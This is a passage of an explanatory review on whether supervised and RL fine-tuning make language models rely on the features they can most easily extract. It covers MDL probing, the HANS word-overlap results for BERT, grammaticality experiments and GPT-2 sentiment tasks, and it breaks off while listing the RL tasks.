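# Does Fine-Tuning Favour the Features a Language Model Can Most Easily Extract?

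## What do extractability and evidence mean, and how are they measured?

Developers build most language models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further for a particular job, using a much smaller set of examples or a score to maximise. More than one rule usually fits those examples. For instance, if a model is learning to identify favourable film reviews, and only the favourable ones in its training set are long, it could get every answer right by measuring length. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that extractability and evidence predict which rule the model ends up with. Extractability is how easily the pretrained network can detect each candidate feature, and evidence is how often the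 training examples contradict the wrong rule.

### The word-overlap puzzle

The proposal grew out of a failure of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first of two sentences implies (entails) the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs, and it labelled about 84% of unseen pairs correctly. They then wrote a harder test, HANS, in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. BERT scored 0% where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For instance, it would accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer". Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and linguists 97%. Unlike BERT, the crowd workers did about equally well whether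 or not the correct answer was "entailment".

Evidence from inside the network indicates that BERT records who followed whom. As BERT processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, and these lists are the model's representations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the representations while they hold the model's own weights fixed. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) gave a probe the representations of a verb and of a phrase and trained it to name the phrase's role, such as the one who pushes or the one who gets pushed. They supplied the phrases, so the probe did not have to find them. On the smaller version of BERT, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 91.3 over all roles, and 93.6 on the core roles that matter for the lawyer and the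 judge. A probe that used only context-free word vectors scored about 75. Later papers often quote the result as "over 90% accuracy", but the figure is an F1 score.

MNLI partly explains why fine-tuning did not use this information. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which full word overlap goes with entailment and 261 in which it does not, so the overlap rule is right about 89% of the time it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, and a model could handle those with a separate cue about the word "not". When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS. Some of that gain may come from memorised templates, since BERT generalised to some withheld sentence types and failed completely on others. But it seems fair to conclude, as they do, that BERT most likely had the grammatical information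 and that MNLI did little to train it to use that information for inference.

A learner with access to both overlap and a rule about meaning might still be expected to use the rule, because it is always right and overlap is right only most of the time.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each input with a correct answer, and training adjusts the network's weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own response, a reward function (often another trained model) scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for each prompt.

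Both forms constrain the model only on the inputs that training contains. Two rules that agree on all of those inputs get the same loss or reward, even if they differ widely on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, but their scores on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

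The well-known 0% score is one result from that wide range. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best of the 100 copies had not cleanly learned the grammatical rule. Because the copies started from identical pretrained weights, any given feature was equally extractable in all of them. Extractability can therefore make one rule more likely to be learned than another, but it cannot by itself determine what a single run will learn.

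Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. Every learner has one, so saying that a network has an inductive bias explains little. The extractability hypothesis is more specific because it ties this preference to a quantity that researchers can measure before fine-tuning begins.

### Target features, spurious features and four kinds of example

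In this literature, a feature is a property that an input either has or lacks. The target feature, *t*, fully determines the correct label. A spurious feature, *s*, tends to accompany *t* in the training data but does not determine the label. In the lawyer example, *t* is entailment and *s* is word overlap.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner example, applying the idea to RL with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each prompt began with a score, sometimes followed by the word "review", and then gave the opening of a film review for the model to continue. The model earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the score was high and for a negative one if it was low. The target feature is the high score, because it determines which of two reward functions applies. The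 word "review" is the spurious feature.

Two features that each hold or fail give four kinds of prompt:

| Kind | Example prefix | Continuation that earns reward | Continuation if the model relies on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 8/10 review: | positive | positive |
| neither | 3/10: | negative | negative |
| s-only | 3/10 review: | negative | positive |
| t-only | 8/10: | positive | negative |

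(A small wrinkle: Cruz and colleagues define a high score in one place as more than 6 out of 10 and in their task list as 6 to 10. The same list lets low scores run from 1 to 10, presumably a slip, since a "low" 9/10 would be the same prompt as a high one.)

If training contains only "both" and "neither" prompts, four rules fit perfectly: "high score", "the word review", "high score and the word review", and "high score or the word review". Adding s-only prompts, where a low score comes with the word, eliminates "the word review" and the "or" rule, because a positive continuation there earns a low reward. The "and" rule still fits, since a model that writes positive text only when it sees a high score and the word together is rewarded fully on every training prompt. Only a t-only prompt, where a high score comes without the word, would distinguish this rule from "high score".

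Both groups of researchers deliberately leave t-only examples out of training. Lovering and colleagues argue that real datasets always contain shortcuts of some kind, and that practitioners who try to correct a model usually add counterexamples to the shortcut. Leaving out t-only examples keeps the experiments simple, but it also means that the training data never fully isolate the target rule, so success on t-only tests depends partly on the learner's own biases.

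The researchers test the model on s-only examples to see whether it relies on the spurious feature. They report the s-only error, which is the share of those examples the model gets wrong, in a classification task, and the average reward on s-only prompts in the RL task. A model that relies on the word "review" does badly on both measures but still scores well on "both" and "neither" prompts.

### Evidence: the s-only rate

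Evidence, in the narrow sense that the experiments use, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without the target feature:

$$p = \frac{|D_{\text{s-only}}|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the training set. Cruz and colleagues split the remaining examples equally between "both" and "neither". With their 24,576 prompts and $p = 0.05$, about 1,229 prompts pair a low score with the word "review", and the other 23,347 are divided evenly between the two uninformative kinds.

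Under this design, a model that used *s* alone would be wrong on a fraction $p$ of its training data. The word "review" goes with a high score in $(1-p)/(1+p)$ of its appearances, which is all of them when $p = 0$, about 90% when $p = 0.05$, and a third when $p = 0.5$.

In MNLI, 261 of the 392,702 training pairs are exceptions to the overlap shortcut. Because $p$ is defined as a share of all training examples, its value here is about 0.0007 (0.07%). Among the pairs with full overlap, 89% are entailments, which is similar to the rate in a dataset with $p$ near 0.05. The shortcut therefore fails often among the pairs it applies to, but very rarely in the training set as a whole, which determines the training loss. The comparison is loose because MNLI also contains entailments without full overlap and many other cues.

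### Extractability: counting the bits

Extractability, the harder of the two notions to define, is how easily a feature can be detected. For example, it should be easier to detect that a sentence contains "dog" than that "dog" is the subject of "run", even if a good enough classifier can eventually do both. Lovering and colleagues measure this difference using minimum description length (MDL), a method from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). A feature's MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit its labels to someone who already has the inputs. A lower MDL means a more extractable feature.

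Voita and Titov imagine that Alice and Bob have the same list of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which record whether the feature is present in each input. If the two share a classifier that predicts labels from inputs, Alice can use it to send Bob the labels in fewer bits. When the classifier gives the true label probability $q$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is about 0.015 bits at a probability of 0.99, one bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Classifiers minimise this same quantity, the log loss, in training, so the better a classifier predicts the labels, the more it compresses them.

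But Alice and Bob have no trained classifier at the start, and sending one would take a great many bits. The prequential (or online) code avoids sending one. They agree in advance on a network, its random initial weights and a training procedure, and then proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes, or one bit per label for a present/absent feature.
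2. Alice and Bob each train the agreed network on the labels that Bob now has. They obtain identical classifiers.
3. Alice encodes the next block with that classifier, at the log loss it incurs on labels it has not yet seen.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

The description length is the total:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

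Here $x$ stands for the inputs and $y$ for the labels, $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$ mark the ends of the blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the classifier trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first contains a thousandth of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the number of labels sent so far, so the last block is half of the dataset.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dawid in 1984 and Rissanen in 1978. Blier and Ollivier applied it to neural networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) and found that it compresses well. They encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of what a uniform code needs.

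A small example with invented losses shows how the sum behaves. It uses 800 labelled prompts, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. In one run the labels show whether the word "review" appears, and in the other they show whether the score is high.

| Block | Labels | "review": bits per label | "review": bits | High score: bits per label | High score: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
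| 2 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | | **170** | | **390** |

The relative extractability is MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), here 170/390, or about 0.44. A ratio below 1 means that the spurious feature is easier to extract than the target. For the real prompts, Cruz and colleagues measured description lengths of 117 for the word "review" and 207 for the high score, which gives a ratio of 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over repeated runs.

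The total can be pictured as the area under a curve of loss against the number of training examples, so a feature whose curve drops early has a small area. Voita and Titov also divide the total into two parts. Suppose that both classifiers, after training on all 800 labels, predict them with a loss of 0.05 bits each. Then Bob would need only 40 bits in each column to recover the labels if he had the finished classifier from the start. The other 130 and 350 bits are needed because the classifier has to be learned along the way, and Voita and Titov interpret them as the bits needed to describe the model itself. This interpretation rested on intuition until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the number of extra bits is an upper bound on a description length for the network's trained parameters.

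Measuring MDL for a feature requires sets of examples that differ only in that feature. For MDL(*s*), Lovering and colleagues train a classifier to tell s-only examples from "neither" examples, since the target is absent from both. For MDL(*t*), they would ideally compare t-only with "neither", but t-only sentences are often hard to write in natural language, so for English text they compare s-only with "both". The two comparisons for MDL(*t*) gave similar estimates on artificial data. Lovering and colleagues also update the whole network while training the classifier, whereas Voita and Titov freeze the network. This difference affects whether MDL measures what a representation already contains (see the later discussion of causation).

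The total description length can exceed that of a uniform code. One of Lovering and colleagues' artificial features, "the first number in the sequence equals the last", needed 398 kilobits for 200,000 binary labels, about twice the 200 kilobits a uniform code would need. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a classifier that has seen few examples makes confident wrong predictions. Each such mistake adds several bits, whereas a 50/50 prediction would add one.

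The ratio also depends on the number of labels, the network and the vocabulary. In the example above, another 800 labels at 0.05 bits each would add 40 bits to both totals and move the ratio from 0.44 to 0.49 without any change in the features. For the same first-equals-last feature, compared with the presence of the symbol 2, Lovering and colleagues report a ratio of 0.001 with one small network, and Cruz and colleagues report 0.29 with another. The ratio is best used to rank pairs of features within one study, because the same value in two papers need not mean the same thing.

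### Why probe accuracy is not enough

Many features can be detected with nearly the same accuracy once a probe has used all of its training data, so comparing accuracy, though simpler, can hide differences between them. In the worked example, both classifiers could reach 98% accuracy without changing any of the figures in the table.

The amount of training data matters in the word-overlap puzzle. The semantic-role training set that Voita and Titov reuse from Tenney and colleagues has 598,983 labelled verb-phrase pairs, enough for a probe to name roles well. MNLI had 261 examples that count against word overlap, and a model could explain away about half of them through negation. Even if a classifier can recover a feature from hundreds of thousands of direct labels, a few hundred indirect examples may be far too few for a model to learn it.

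Voita and Titov show that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also ran a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was *more* accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7% for the real ones. Description length ranked the tasks correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and description length in none.

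The same pattern appears in a comparison of a trained ELMo with a copy whose upper layers have random weights. Their accuracies on a part-of-speech task are close, at 97.8% and 95.7%, but their code lengths are 192 and 294 kilobits, because the probe needed more data with the random copy.

Lovering and colleagues also tried an alternative measure, based on the loss on held-out data, and saw similar overall trends, so the coding interpretation is not essential. The important property of the measure is that it reflects the effort of learning a feature as well as the final result.

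### The two hypotheses

The **extractability hypothesis** is that the more extractable a feature is in the pretrained model, compared with its rival, the more the fine-tuned model will rely on it. The **evidence hypothesis** is that the more training examples count against a feature, the less the fine-tuned model will rely on it.

The second is close to a truism on its own, but together the two predict that the lower the ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), the higher the s-only rate a model should need before it drops the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar trade-off from theory. It treats a neural network as if it minimised the total description length of a rule plus the labels that the rule fails to predict. On this account, the network uses a simple spurious rule when the dataset is small, and switches to a more complex,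 more accurate one once there are enough examples for the savings on labels to exceed the rule's extra length. The paper estimates the length of the rules with the prequential code.

The hypothesis is still an inference when used to explain the lawyer and judge example, because Lovering and colleagues tested it on artificial sequences and grammaticality judgements, where they could control both features, and not on MNLI. For the film reviews, it predicts that GPT-2 will follow the word "review" when $p = 0$, because the word is easier to extract than the score, and will switch to the score only once enough low-scoring prompts also contain the word. If the s-only rate needed for that switch were unrelated to the ratio, the hypothesis would be wrong.

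## Does extractability predict what supervised fine-tuning learns?

To test this, Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of numbers, which let them design both features exactly, and then fine-tuned pretrained language models on English sentences. In both settings, a model generally needed more counterexamples to stop relying on the spurious feature when that feature was much easier to extract than the target feature. The correlation was strong for some language models and modest for others, and it was calculated from only 20 pairs of features.

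### Number sequences

The small network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the network had to answer yes or no. The spurious feature was always the presence of the symbol 2. Lovering and colleagues paired it with four target features of increasing difficulty (the example sequences here have only five symbols):

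| Target feature | Example | MDL(*s*), kilobits | MDL(*t*), kilobits | MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated symbol | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First symbol equals last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

Learning to detect that the first and last symbols match takes about a thousand times as many bits as learning to detect a 1, because the network has to learn what equality means across 50,000 symbols instead of learning about a single symbol.

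The researchers started with a training set of 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. They then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with s-only sequences, which contain a 2 but lack the target feature. When the target was "contains a 1", the network made no test errors once 0.1% of the training set (200 sequences) was s-only. When the target was "first symbol equals last", it failed to learn the correct rule even when a large share of the training set contradicted the shortcut.

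Because the sequences are artificial, Lovering and colleagues could also test on t-only examples, which have the target feature but no 2. Every network eventually classified the "both" sequences correctly, but the networks whose target feature was hard to extract kept making mistakes on t-only ones. A network would behave this way if it had learned the "and" rule from the film-review example and labelled a sequence positive only when both features were present.

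The result fits the hypothesis, but the test is fairly coarse. Three of the four ratios lie between 0.001 and 0.002 and the fourth is 1.26, so the experiment compares one easy target with three very hard ones. It is also unclear how much of the failure reflects a preference for the easier rule. A network that takes hundreds of kilobits to learn a rule from direct labels might fail to learn it from mixed evidence even if no easier rule were available.

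### English sentences

The language experiments deal better with both problems. The task was to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the target feature was whether the sentence obeys one of three rules of English:

- **Subject-verb agreement.** "The girls are playing" is fine, and "the girls is playing" is not.
- **Negative polarity items.** Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, usually a negative one. "No girl ever played" is fine, and "a girl ever played" is not.
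- **Filler-gap dependencies.** A verb such as "recognized" can lack its object if a word like "what" stands in for it. "I know what you recognized" is fine, and "I know that you recognized" is not.

The researchers then added cues that accompanied grammatical sentences in training, such as sentence length, tense, particular words, or whether the nouns were singular. In one agreement dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical training sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The matching s-only sentence, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman", keeps the singular noun but breaks the agreement rule. The researchers combined rules, cues and simpler or more complex sentence templates to make 20 datasets: seven for agreement, four for polarity items and nine for filler-gap dependencies.

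Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on each dataset: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining) and T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another). They also trained an LSTM on GloVe vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, so an s-only rate of 0.1% means two counterexamples and 1% means 20. They ran each condition with three random seeds.

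For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model's test F-score exceeded 0.99. This rate measures how much evidence the model needed before it stopped relying on the shortcut. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this rate and the MDL ratio. A correlation of −1 would mean that the model always needed less evidence for a pair with a higher ratio, and 0 would mean no relationship. They repeated the calculation with the description length of each feature alone and with the difference MDL(*s*) − MDL(*t*).

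| Model | MDL(*t*) alone | MDL(*s*) alone | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | **−0.82** | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | **−0.74** | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | **−0.67** | −0.74 |
| GloVe LSTM | 0.36 | −0.49 | **−0.58** | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | **−0.50** | −0.52 |

All five correlations with the ratio have the predicted sign. BERT and T5 also scored above 99% on every target feature when the researchers tested it in isolation, so these two models could have learned the target feature even in the cases where they followed a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may leave a model insensitive to a feature it can use when an easier one is available.

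The hypothesis also predicts that a model should choose the target feature without any counterexamples if the target is easier to extract. Models did this for pairs with high ratios, learning the grammatical rule even at an s-only rate of zero, where the planted cue would have fitted the training data equally well. They therefore did not always prefer shallow cues. In one dataset, the filler-gap rule took 299 bits to extract in BERT, while the planted cue about singular nouns took 3,421, so the grammatical rule was easier to extract even though a linguist would call it the deeper feature.

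### How far to trust the correlations

Relative extractability mostly predicts better than the extractability of either feature alone, but how much better varies by model. The difference is clearest for T5, where the spurious feature's description length predicts poorly (−0.27) and the ratio predicts fairly well (−0.67). For RoBERTa, the ratio is barely better (−0.74 against −0.73).

One likely reason is that the datasets vary the spurious feature much more than the target. BERT's description lengths run from 93 to 443 bits for the targets and from 12 to 3,421 bits for the spurious features. Ranking pairs by the ratio of the two lengths is therefore not very different from ranking them by the spurious feature alone. The experiment gives good evidence that more extractable shortcuts are harder to train away, but weaker evidence that a more extractable target helps.

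The sample is also small. A standard approximation that treats the 20 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT's correlation with the ratio and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2's. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse three grammatical rules and a handful of cues. The order of the models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

Some differences between models have mundane explanations. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models, possibly because Lovering and colleagues attached a new classifier to it after having trouble training it in its usual text-to-text form. The GloVe network could learn only 11 of the 20 target features in isolation. Its correlation also disappears (0.02) when the researchers replace MDL with the area under the held-out loss curve, while the other four models keep correlations between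 −0.56 and −0.81.

The measurements overlap, but this probably doesn't explain the result. For English text, MDL(*t*) comes from separating s-only sentences from "both" sentences, and a model must make the same distinction to pass the final test, so the overlap alone might produce some correlation. If it explained the result, however, MDL(*t*) by itself should be a strong predictor, and it is the weakest predictor in the table for every model except T5.

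The outcome measure is also limited because it shows whether a model uses the target feature, but not whether it has stopped using the spurious one. The English test sets contain no t-only sentences (those with the target feature but not the spurious one), so a model that requires both the grammatical rule and the planted cue would get a perfect score. Lovering and colleagues also point out that their correlations do not establish that extractability causes feature use.

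### More pretraining shifts the preference

If pretraining determines which features are easy to extract, changing the amount of pretraining should change what the model learns from the same fine-tuning data. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

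Their test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features include having an adjective and having a main verb that ends in "-ing". The surface features include containing the word "the", having more than a certain number of words, and being in title case. For instance, every positive training sentence might have both an adjective and "the" ("The old cat slept"), while every negative sentence has neither ("A cat slept"). The researchers then test the model on sentences with only one of the two features, such as "An old cat slept" and "The cat slept".

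Warstadt and colleagues summarise the model's answers with a linguistic bias score. It is 1 if the model consistently follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it consistently follows the surface rule, and 0 if it shows no preference. The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, and often use different words, so a model cannot succeed by memorising. In some runs, they also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that support the linguistic rule. These included both s-only and t-only sentences, which rules out the "and" rule that Lovering and colleagues left open. They carried out 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total.

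They first checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels. Most could, even with little pretraining, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. They excluded the runs that failed this check from their summary of the results.

On the fully ambiguous tasks, every model with up to 1 billion words of pretraining had a clear overall preference for surface rules. Only RoBERTa-base often chose the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. **The shift in preference therefore happened somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.**

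Below that point, more pretraining still reduced the evidence that a model needed:

| Pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which linguistic rules began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Never completed the switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Partway through the switch at 0% |

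On the task that pairs irregular past-tense verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 0.1% of its training data, or ten sentences, to adopt the linguistic rule. The 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 1%.

Where the shift occurs is uncertain because only one model, the public RoBERTa-base, was pretrained on more than 1 billion words. Its pretraining text included news and web pages, while the other models were trained only on encyclopedia articles and books. The researchers also used smaller networks for the smaller datasets to prevent overfitting. These differences, as well as the amount of text, could have contributed to the change in preference.

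The choice of surface feature also made a large difference. Without any disambiguating examples, most of the models followed the linguistic rule over sentence length, but they strongly preferred title case and, to a lesser extent, word order and the presence of "the". The extractability hypothesis would explain this if sentence length were hard to extract, but Warstadt and colleagues did not measure this. The BERT measurements of Lovering and colleagues suggest the opposite, since length took fewer bits than the target in all four datasets that used it as a cue. The two groups defined length differently and used different models, so the conflict is unresolved and does not refute the hypothesis.

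### Does extractability change over the same range?

Warstadt and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model first learns to represent linguistic features and only much later learns that they matter. A simpler explanation, based on the extractability hypothesis, is that linguistic features keep getting easier to extract and the model comes to prefer them as a result. Good accuracy on the single-feature tasks does not rule this out, because a model can reach similar accuracy on features that differ in extractability.

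Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) made the measurements closest to a test in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* They took the same 13 models, added three copies of RoBERTa-base with random weights, and measured description length on ten probing tasks such as parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and semantic roles. They expected description length to keep falling after probe accuracy levelled off, in line with the late shift in preference, but the two curves looked much the same. Most of the fall in description length came before 100 million words of pretraining data, and even earlier for syntactic features.

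The preference shifted between 1 billion and 30 billion words, when the description length of most linguistic features had nearly stopped falling. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis.

The total may obscure a later change, because it combines the bits that correct a trained classifier's mistakes with the bits needed to learn the classifier. The correction bits varied much more across the models, so the total mostly tracks final accuracy. The learning bits are closer to what "easy to extract" means, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent trend in them. On many tasks the learning bits began to fall once pretraining was large enough, but not on others. They were generally lowest for the networks with random weights, because the classifier could learn almost nothing from them and so had little to encode. The learning bits are therefore unreliable as a measure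 of extractability on their own. Zhang and colleagues also could not fit a satisfactory curve to the Winograd task, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. They say that more evidence is needed before drawing conclusions about accessibility.

The hypothesis also concerns a ratio, but they measured no surface features. If "contains the word *the*" became harder to extract with more pretraining, the ratio could keep rising after the linguistic features had levelled off. Their probing tasks are not the MSGS features either. They also froze the pretrained network, whereas Lovering and colleagues let the whole network adapt, which may be closer to what happens in fine-tuning. Neither paper measures MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) for the 20 MSGS pairs at each amount of pretraining, which would be a much more direct test. For now, it seems that pretraining changes the preference, but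 that the measured changes in extractability do not yet explain when this happens.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments all use designs from 2019 or earlier. Most current language models are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. GPT-2 is the only decoder Lovering and colleagues tested, and it had the weakest correlation. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of their study on a modern decoder, although one could exist under a different description.

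The nearest thing to an update of the pretraining experiments comes from a 2023 contest to train language models on at most 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, used six ambiguous MSGS tasks to compare the entries. For reference, they also fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a decoder from Meta that saw about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining. The linguistic bias scores were:

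| Linguistic rule / surface rule | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| "Eager to" type of sentence, not "likely to" / contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| "Eager to" type of sentence, not "likely to" / "the" precedes "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 |
| Main verb ends in "-ing" / contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 |
| Main verb ends in "-ing" / "the" precedes "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 |
| Contains an adjective / contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 |
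| Contains an adjective / "the" precedes "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.37 |

Llama 2 is much larger than RoBERTa-base and was trained on far more text, yet it leaned towards the surface rule on four of the six tasks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that MSGS measures which kind of rule a model favours, not whether it has learned a construction. A low score therefore does not mean that Llama 2 lacks the grammar.

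Two of the contest entries did better after pretraining on at most 100 million words. ELC-BERT, which changes how each layer combines the output of earlier layers, averaged 0.10. Contextualizer, which changes how the training text is ordered and grouped, averaged 0.24. So factors other than the amount of pretraining also matter, and Llama 2's result makes it hard to argue that enough text reliably produces a preference for linguistic rules.

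The scores for RoBERTa-base call for caution with all of these numbers. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues reported that this model usually preferred linguistic rules to the presence of "the", and they singled out rules about verb forms as a striking example. In the BabyLM results, the same public model scores −0.95 on the task that pits the "-ing" rule against "the". The BabyLM organisers removed sentences with words that were rare in the contest's training text and used their own fine-tuning settings. Either change might have contributed to the difference, as might ordinary variation between runs, which also affected the 100 copies of BERT. The six tasks also leave out sentence length, the surface feature that the 2020 models mostly ignored, so the averages are not comparable with the earlier results over all 20 tasks.

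None of this tests the extractability hypothesis itself, because the BabyLM evaluation did not measure description lengths. There is some reason to expect different ratios in newer models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect one type of ungrammatical sentence also work on other types, especially in larger models. If a model has a general signal for grammaticality, the three rules that Lovering and colleagues used may be much easier to extract than they were in BERT, and fine-tuned models should then rely on the planted cues less often. But this is an inference from probe accuracy, without a measurement of how easy the rival cues are to extract.

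Large language models still learn shortcuts. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested them on the task from the lawyer and judge example, using a cue based on word frequency. The models tended to answer correctly when the cue agreed with the right answer and made more mistakes when it did not. This pattern was stronger in models fine-tuned on inference data, so fine-tuning seems to have increased their reliance on the cue, much as fine-tuning on MNLI increased BERT's reliance on word overlap.

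## Does reinforcement learning fine-tuning show the same bias?

RL gives the model only a score for its own text instead of a correct answer, so a bias found in supervised fine-tuning might not appear in RL. Cruz and colleagues ran the most direct test and found a bias in the same direction: when the training prompts contained no counterexamples, GPT-2 tended to act on whichever feature was easier to extract. Their evidence is weaker than the supervised evidence because it comes from only a handful of tasks, and one of the results they count as support probably has a different explanation.

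### Rewarding the right sentiment

GPT-2 tends to write positive text by default, so the researchers started from a copy that had already been trained further on IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. The model writes a continuation for each prompt in a batch, and training then raises the probability of continuations that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. PPO also limits the size of each update so that a few lucky scores cannot change the model drastically.

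The score came from another language model, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative. If $M$ is its rating of how positive a text is, the reward for continuing the prompt $x$ with the text $y$ is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=1\\ -M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=0\end{cases}$$

where $x+y$ is the prompt followed by the continuation, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the prompt has the target feature. The researchers rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. Because the classifier reads the prompt too, about a quarter of the text it rates (16 tokens of 64) was there before the model wrote anything. A glowing opening raises $M$ whatever comes next, so the reward is a noisier signal than a correct label.

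They used six pairs of features:

| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(*s*) | MDL(*t*) | MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace count | Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| Score | High score | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| Film or movie | "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Hash first | Dollar sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
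| Dollar first | Dollar sign | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Opening hyphen | Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

In the film-or-movie task, the model should write something positive after "film" and something negative after "movie", and ignore whether the prompt starts with "A". The word "film" is feature t, and the opening "A" is feature s. Every prompt starts with one of four phrases: "A film review:" has both features, "Film review:" has only t, "A movie review:" has only s, and "Movie review:" has neither.

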